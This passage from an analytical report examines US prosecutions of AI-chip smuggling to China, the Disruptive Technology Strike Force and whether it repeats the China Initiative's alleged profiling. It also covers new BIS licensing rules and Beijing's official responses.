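Some of the goods were never exported. In the Ho case, law enforcement stopped two of the four exports, which together contained ten supercomputers and 50 Nvidia H200 chips. In the Zheng case, the hardware supplier and the chipmaker blocked the sale of 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for which the buyer had paid over $20 million in advance. The supplier noticed that a company in China was involved and that nobody from the supposed Thai customer was on an email about the compliance review. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the customer. A second order, for 500 servers, also fell through. According to The Daily Signal, the complaint says that Nvidia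 and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement.

Company checks are weak against insiders, who know how they work. If the charges against Liaw are true, a senior executive and board member at Super Micro helped deceive his own company's compliance staff. The staff visited a warehouse in August 2025 and, prosecutors say, saw thousands of non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. Super Micro's controls seem to have helped catch outsiders in another case but failed against its own people in this one. Prosecutions may matter most for insiders, since an executive has a career, a home and assets in the United States to lose.

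US authorities have also reached a larger share of the defendants in the chip cases than in the Strike Force's early cases. Of the 14 people charged in the five chip cases, 13 have been in custody or appeared in an American court, and only Chang is known to be at large. As many as 11 of the 23 defendants in the Strike Force's first-year cases may have been out of reach. The newer defendants include the chief executive of a Virginia IT company and Super Micro's co-founder, who both face up to 20 years in prison on the main charge.

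Only two of the 14 people arrested, Hsu and Sun, are confirmed to have pleaded guilty. There may be more, because EconoTimes reports guilty pleas and judgments across the cases without listing them all. It also mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence, so prosecutors could lose some of these cases.

None of the 14 is accused of being the final user of the chips in China, either. The charges against Gong and Yuan refer to employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, but the announcement lists no charges against those employees. As long as the buyers avoid prosecution and keep paying, they can look for new brokers to replace the ones in prison.

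More staff would help the government detect more smuggling and act on it faster. BIS asked for $450 million and 290 more agents for fiscal 2027. Congress's decision on the request is unconfirmed. More agents would also need more prosecutors to take their cases, but the National Security Division has lost many of its prosecutors.

### More enforcement or more smuggling?

The number of chip cases depends on both the number of smuggling schemes and the share that investigators catch, so the rise from none in the Strike Force's first year to five in a later period of under a year doesn't by itself show that prosecutions deter smuggling. Five prosecutions could come from ten schemes with half of them caught, or from 50 schemes with a tenth caught. A smuggler should worry about a one-in-two chance of being caught, but probably not about a one-in-ten chance.

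The five cases described here probably account for most of the 17 chip-smuggling defendants whom the Justice and Commerce Departments claimed in November 2026. The number of defendants is evidence of effort, but not of whether smuggling has fallen. The value of the goods in the cases is an even worse measure of the trend, because the Liaw case alone makes up more than half of the minimum total of $970 million. Another indictment of that size would raise the total by about half without any change in the amount of smuggling.

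Cases that do not lead to charges are even harder to interpret. The inquiry into Megaspeed, for example, had led to no announced charges by mid-November 2026. This could mean that investigators are being careful, that the evidence is weak or that the inquiry was bungled. Lawmakers are examining whether it was bungled, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and House Democrats have asked for records.

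### Changes to the rules

Prosecution is only one influence on smuggling, because the government also decides which chips buyers in China can get legally. On the day the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, the Trump administration's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China drew most of the attention. The Wire China pointed out that many of the chips in the Gatekeeper case were H200s.

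The decision could reduce smuggling. A Chinese company that can buy H200s openly has less reason to pay a broker extra for them, so the profit on smuggled ones should fall. How far it falls depends on the supply and price of legal chips. But demand for better chips would remain, and smugglers could concentrate on the models that are still banned. The Liaw indictment also covers the newer B200, and the Taiwanese case is about B300s.

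The same decision may also weaken the threat of punishment. It is harder to convince a jury or a salesman that shipping a chip to China endangers the country when the government has approved sales of the same chip. The approval looks like a weak legal defence, because the charges in these cases concern exports without a licence, and permission for later sales does not cover earlier ones. The bigger risk is that smugglers come to expect a ban to be lifted before anyone investigates them.

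BIS moved in the opposite direction with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many buyers whose headquarters or parent company are in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, which can use advanced chips this way without importing them.

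The new licensing rule may do more than another round of arrests, because it lets officials examine a sale before the goods leave. The Ho, Zheng and Lui cases all involve alleged routes through Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore. Prosecutors in the Lui case say that exports to the stated destinations did not require licences at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the servers left Los Angeles. Under the new rule, a similar shipment would generally need BIS's approval first. BIS would still have to find out whether the customer was real. In the Liaw case, the defendants allegedly worked hard to make a false customer look convincing.

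## Does it repeat the China Initiative, and how has Beijing responded?

Weak deterrence is an argument for prosecuting more people, but the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, an earlier campaign against technology theft, partly because of complaints about whom it prosecuted. The Strike Force started a year later, and one of its two leaders, Matthew Olsen, was the official who had ended the China Initiative.

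So far, the Strike Force's cases look different from the ones that discredited the China Initiative. Prosecutors did not accuse an academic of hiding ties to China in any of the 14 cases from its first year. But 14 cases are too few to rule out bias, and they don't include people whom agents investigated but never charged.

### Why the China Initiative ended

The first Trump administration launched the China Initiative in November 2018, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2024), which represents Asian American and immigrant researchers. The programme was meant to fight Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft, but prosecutors also used it against professors who had allegedly failed to disclose links with Chinese institutions to American funding agencies. Failing to disclose such a link does not necessarily involve revealing secrets, and scientists warned that the focus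 on grant fraud would discourage research.

Several of these prosecutions failed. The department accused Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, of omitting ties to Chinese government institutions from a grant application, then dropped the charges in early 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of deceiving NASA, according to NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback*.

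MIT Technology Review found in December 2021 that nearly 90% of the programme's defendants were of Chinese descent, according to Axios' *Lawmakers and advocates say ending China Initiative a "first step" for DOJ*. Olsen closed the programme in February 2022. He said his review had found no indication of racial bias, but he moved the department to a broader approach based on threats from several countries, partly because of concerns about profiling. Judy Chu, a California Democrat who chaired the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, rejected his finding and said the department had started from people's ethnic background, family ties or research collaborations.

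Olsen was judging his own department, so his finding carries limited weight. The 90% figure doesn't prove Chu's claim either, because many people charged under a programme against Chinese espionage would probably have Chinese connections even if prosecutors chose cases fairly. The collapsed cases are stronger evidence of a problem, since they suggest that prosecutors charged some people without enough proof.

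A year before the Strike Force was created, advocates already worried that the China Initiative would return under another name. Stop AAPI Hate, a coalition against anti-Asian racism, raised that concern on the day the initiative ended. Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, said that "getting rid of the name is not enough" and called for changes to the policies that allow profiling in national-security work.

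### The critics have mostly fought a different battle

No Asian American or civil-rights group is known to have issued a statement naming the Strike Force. The comparison comes mainly from press coverage. The Taipei Times report on the unit's launch mentioned the China Initiative and the accusations of racism it had drawn. When the unit announced its first five cases, the American Institute of Physics' science-policy news service noted that Olsen had retired the China Initiative label. Neither outlet accused the new unit of profiling.

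The groups have focused on stopping Congress from reviving the China Initiative itself. In March 2024 the House dropped an instruction to revive the programme from its fiscal 2024 spending bill, after nearly 50 groups had opposed it, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Coalition of Asian American and Allied Partners Successfully Stop House Attempt*. House Republicans then put a similar instruction in the fiscal 2025 bill, and the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus complained. In September 2024 the House also passed a separate bill to create a successor programme, but it did not become law. Lance Gooden, the Texas Republican who led the debate for the bill's supporters, called the Chinese Communist Party "the single greatest threat to the American people", according to the Congressional Record. A spokeswoman for Advancing Justice – AAJC told AIP that the bill would bring back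 the China Initiative in all but name.

The next attempt to revive the China Initiative came in September 2025, in a report attached to the House's fiscal 2026 spending bill for the Commerce and Justice Departments. The appropriations committee advanced the package by 34 votes to 28. Its chairman, Tom Cole, defended the provision as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) announced that 82 organisations had signed a letter asking Congress to remove the provision. Chu and Senator Hirono of Hawaii also wrote to appropriators, and more than 1,000 academics and other supporters joined the campaign.

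Congress removed the language that would have ordered a revival of the China Initiative before the final vote on 8 January 2026, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations Secure Removal* (2026). Gang Chen welcomed the result in the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) but said that universities and funding agencies had to stay vigilant. He had reason to be cautious, because Congress had not forbidden a revival.

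Less than three months later, on 26 March 2026, the House Judiciary Committee approved a new version of Gooden's bill, H.R. 1468, by 14 votes to 9, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Advancing Justice – AAJC condemned the vote in *Asian Americans Advancing Justice*. The committee sent the bill to the full House in June, and there is no known floor vote.

H.R. 1468, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would set up a "CCP Initiative" in the National Security Division for six years. One of its tasks would be a strategy against "nontraditional collectors", people who are not professional spies but gather sensitive technology for any foreign government. The bill directs the strategy at transfers to China and expressly includes researchers in laboratories and universities. The attorney general would have to report each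 year on the programme's progress, resources and effect on Chinese espionage. The report would not have to cover the ethnicity of defendants or the number of investigations that end without charges, figures that would help test for profiling.

The bill would also keep the new programme separate from any other Justice Department initiative against threats from foreign states, presumably including the Strike Force if it still operates. So the bill's supporters apparently don't regard the Strike Force as a replacement for the China Initiative. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1468, Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) projects no effect on direct spending, so any new money would have to come through the annual spending bills. Without new money, the programme would draw staff from the already depleted National Security Division.

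### How the caseloads compare

The China Initiative focused on one country, whereas half of the Strike Force's first-year cases concern Russia. The table sorts the 23 defendants on the Justice Department fact sheet by the country that allegedly stood to receive the technology. The last column is partly a guess, because the department describes five of the defendants as Chinese nationals but gives no nationality or ethnicity for Chenguang Gong, Liming Li and Weibao Wang, who are included because of their names.

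| Destination | Cases | Defendants | Chinese nationals or apparently of Chinese descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Iran | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 23 | 8 |

Eight of the 23 defendants, or 35%, were of Chinese descent, far below the China Initiative's nearly 90%. But the Russia cases explain most of the gap. Without them the share is eight of 11, or 73%, and it would have been 91% if two of the other three defendants had been of Chinese descent. The lower overall share therefore shows that the Strike Force has a wider remit, but it is very little evidence of how prosecutors choose defendants when a case involves China.

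The alleged conduct is a better point of comparison. Prosecutors accused Gong, Li and Wang of taking secrets from the American companies they had worked for. In the fourth China case, they charged Hans De Geetere, a Belgian, with exporting accelerometers used in aircraft and military systems. In the Iran cases, the five Chinese nationals allegedly supplied drone, missile or weapons materials through Chinese companies. All of these charges concern specific goods or files, whereas Chen was charged over what he had written on a form.

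Some overlap with the China Initiative remains. According to the complaint against him, Gong had sought money from Chinese "talent programmes", government schemes that recruit experts abroad. AIP reported that another defendant, evidently Li, who allegedly stole source code for 3D modelling, had tried to join the Thousand Talents programme, one of the best known of these schemes. Applying to such a programme is not in itself a crime. It can help to show a motive if prosecutors also prove the theft, but it would be a worrying reason to start investigating someone.

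Gong pleaded guilty, so his case did not collapse as Chen's did. None of the other seven defendants in the table's last column is known to have been acquitted or had charges dropped, but none is confirmed to have been convicted either, so the lack of known failures is mildly reassuring at best. The later cases with unconfirmed names could also include one involving an academic.

### What the numbers can't show about bias

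A count of defendants is not enough to measure bias, because a researcher would also need to know how many people committed similar offences and how many of them the authorities pursued.

Eight of the 11 defendants in the China and Iran cases are of Chinese descent, but that count alone can't show whether prosecutors treated people unequally, because it leaves out offenders who weren't charged. Suppose, using invented figures, that the defendants came from a group of 80 offenders of Chinese descent and 30 others. Prosecutors would then have charged 10% of each. If the group instead had 40 offenders of Chinese descent and 60 others, they would have charged 20% of the first and 5% of the second, which would suggest unequal treatment. Even then, prosecutors might have had a fair reason for the difference, such as more serious thefts.

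The choice of target countries complicates this further, because a rule about countries can affect mainly one ethnic group without any official intending it. Two engineers might copy the same files, one before taking a job in Shanghai and the other before taking one in Munich. The Strike Force exists to pursue only the first case. The department can say that it chooses by destination because of what a government there might do with the technology, but people with family and professional ties to China are more likely to take the job in Shanghai.

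The files that could help settle the question are mostly confidential. They would show what first drew agents' attention to each person, how many investigations ended without charges and whether similar conduct by others went unpunished. Olsen's 2022 review is the closest thing to an official answer on profiling, but it covered the China Initiative. The department has made no known reply to the claim that the Strike Force repeats that initiative.

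### Effects on researchers

The evidence that the China Initiative harmed research comes largely from advocates and affected scientists. In testimony to a congressional roundtable, Advancing Justice – AAJC (2021) said that the programme was ruining lives and having a "broader chilling effect" on Asian American and immigrant communities. NextShark reports that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to over 2,600 in 2021, and blames the China Initiative for part of the rise. But the period starts eight years before the programme did and includes the pandemic and China's efforts to recruit scientists. The two figures alone don't show how much each factor contributed, and both predate the Strike Force.

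The Strike Force's own effect on academics has not been measured. Soon after its launch, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) advised universities to prepare for closer scrutiny of all dealings with China and Russia, and to monitor researchers' compliance with their grant terms day to day. Law firms sell this kind of advice, so they have some reason to stress the risk. But if universities follow the advice, the Strike Force could affect academics without charging any, because closer monitoring may lead some to drop legal collaborations with Chinese colleagues.

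More recent complaints concern the government as a whole. Seth (2026) reports in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* that Robert Fisher, a defence lawyer and former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that the United States was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Fisher described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and stops at the border. Most had not led to charges. Seth also reports that Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after federal officers questioned Wang. The Strike Force has no known connection to that questioning or to the investigations Fisher described.

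One lawyer's clients are a poor sample, and Fisher's work might have grown for other reasons. But if the account is right, the main burden now falls on people who are never prosecuted, so a clean record among the Strike Force's credited cases would not rule it out.

### What Beijing has said about the Strike Force

Chinese officials, unlike the American civil-rights groups, have criticised the unit by name. The first known official reply came from the Commerce Ministry a week after the launch, when spokeswoman Shu Jueting said that China deplored and rejected the move and called the accusations behind it "groundless" (Ministry of Commerce, *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (February 23, 2023)*, 2023). She said that China had always protected intellectual property and supported normal technical exchange. She accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far, abusing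 export controls and interfering in cooperation between companies, which she said had disrupted markets and supply chains.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's best-documented statement on the Strike Force came in May 2023, the day after the Justice Department announced the unit's first five cases. When Agence France-Presse asked about the charges against Chinese and Russian nationals, the spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said he had no information on the cases but criticised the unit's creation. He accused the United States of politicising technology and using it as a weapon to hold back other countries, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on May 17, 2023* (2023). He also urged the United States to "stop abusing judicial power to target Chinese researchers" and promised to protect the lawful rights of Chinese citizens.

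That last complaint resembles American criticism of the China Initiative, but it fits the five cases badly. The defendants included an aircraft-parts dealer, a Greek businessman and two former employees of Californian companies, and none of the charges was about academic research. Wang Wenbin had just said that he knew nothing about the cases, and he didn't deny any particular allegation. Shu's rejection was equally general, and she made it before the unit had announced any cases.

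Other Chinese statements from the same period concern export controls, not the Strike Force. On 10 February 2023, six days before the launch, another Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered a question about an American agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict semiconductor exports. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2023* (2023), she attacked "long-arm jurisdiction", the practice of applying American law to foreign companies. Her argument could also apply to some of the unit's later cases.

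It is unconfirmed how the ministries or China's embassy in Washington responded to the AI-chip prosecutions of 2025 and 2026, such as the server case the Department of Justice announced in March 2026. Beijing's response to these later cases may have differed from its 2023 statements.

### The American answer

The US government justifies the unit by pointing to how foreign states might use the technology. In its launch announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce mentioned surveillance programmes that enable human rights abuses, as well as weapons and codebreaking. Lisa Monaco also gave a reason to distrust private buyers in China, saying that the doctrine of "civil-military fusion" requires any Chinese company that makes an advance with military uses to share it with the state.

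If Monaco is right, a sale to an ordinary Chinese company can strengthen the Chinese military. But by the same reasoning, almost any advanced product could become a security matter, which is close to what Beijing means by overstretching the concept. The security argument is strong in two of the Strike Force's four China cases, those involving Gong's missile-detection files and De Geetere's accelerometers. The other two look more like commercial disputes. Wang's case concerns Apple's work on self-driving cars, and Li allegedly used manufacturing software to build up a competing business. Stealing a trade secret is still a crime, whether or not it threatens national security.

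The Trump administration's decision to allow H200 sales to China has made it somewhat harder to dismiss Beijing's charge that Washington politicises trade. The Justice Department can reply that a licence lets officials see who is buying the chips, while smugglers use false customers to hide the real buyers. That is a good reason to prosecute smugglers, but it doesn't explain why a chip that was too dangerous to sell became acceptable.
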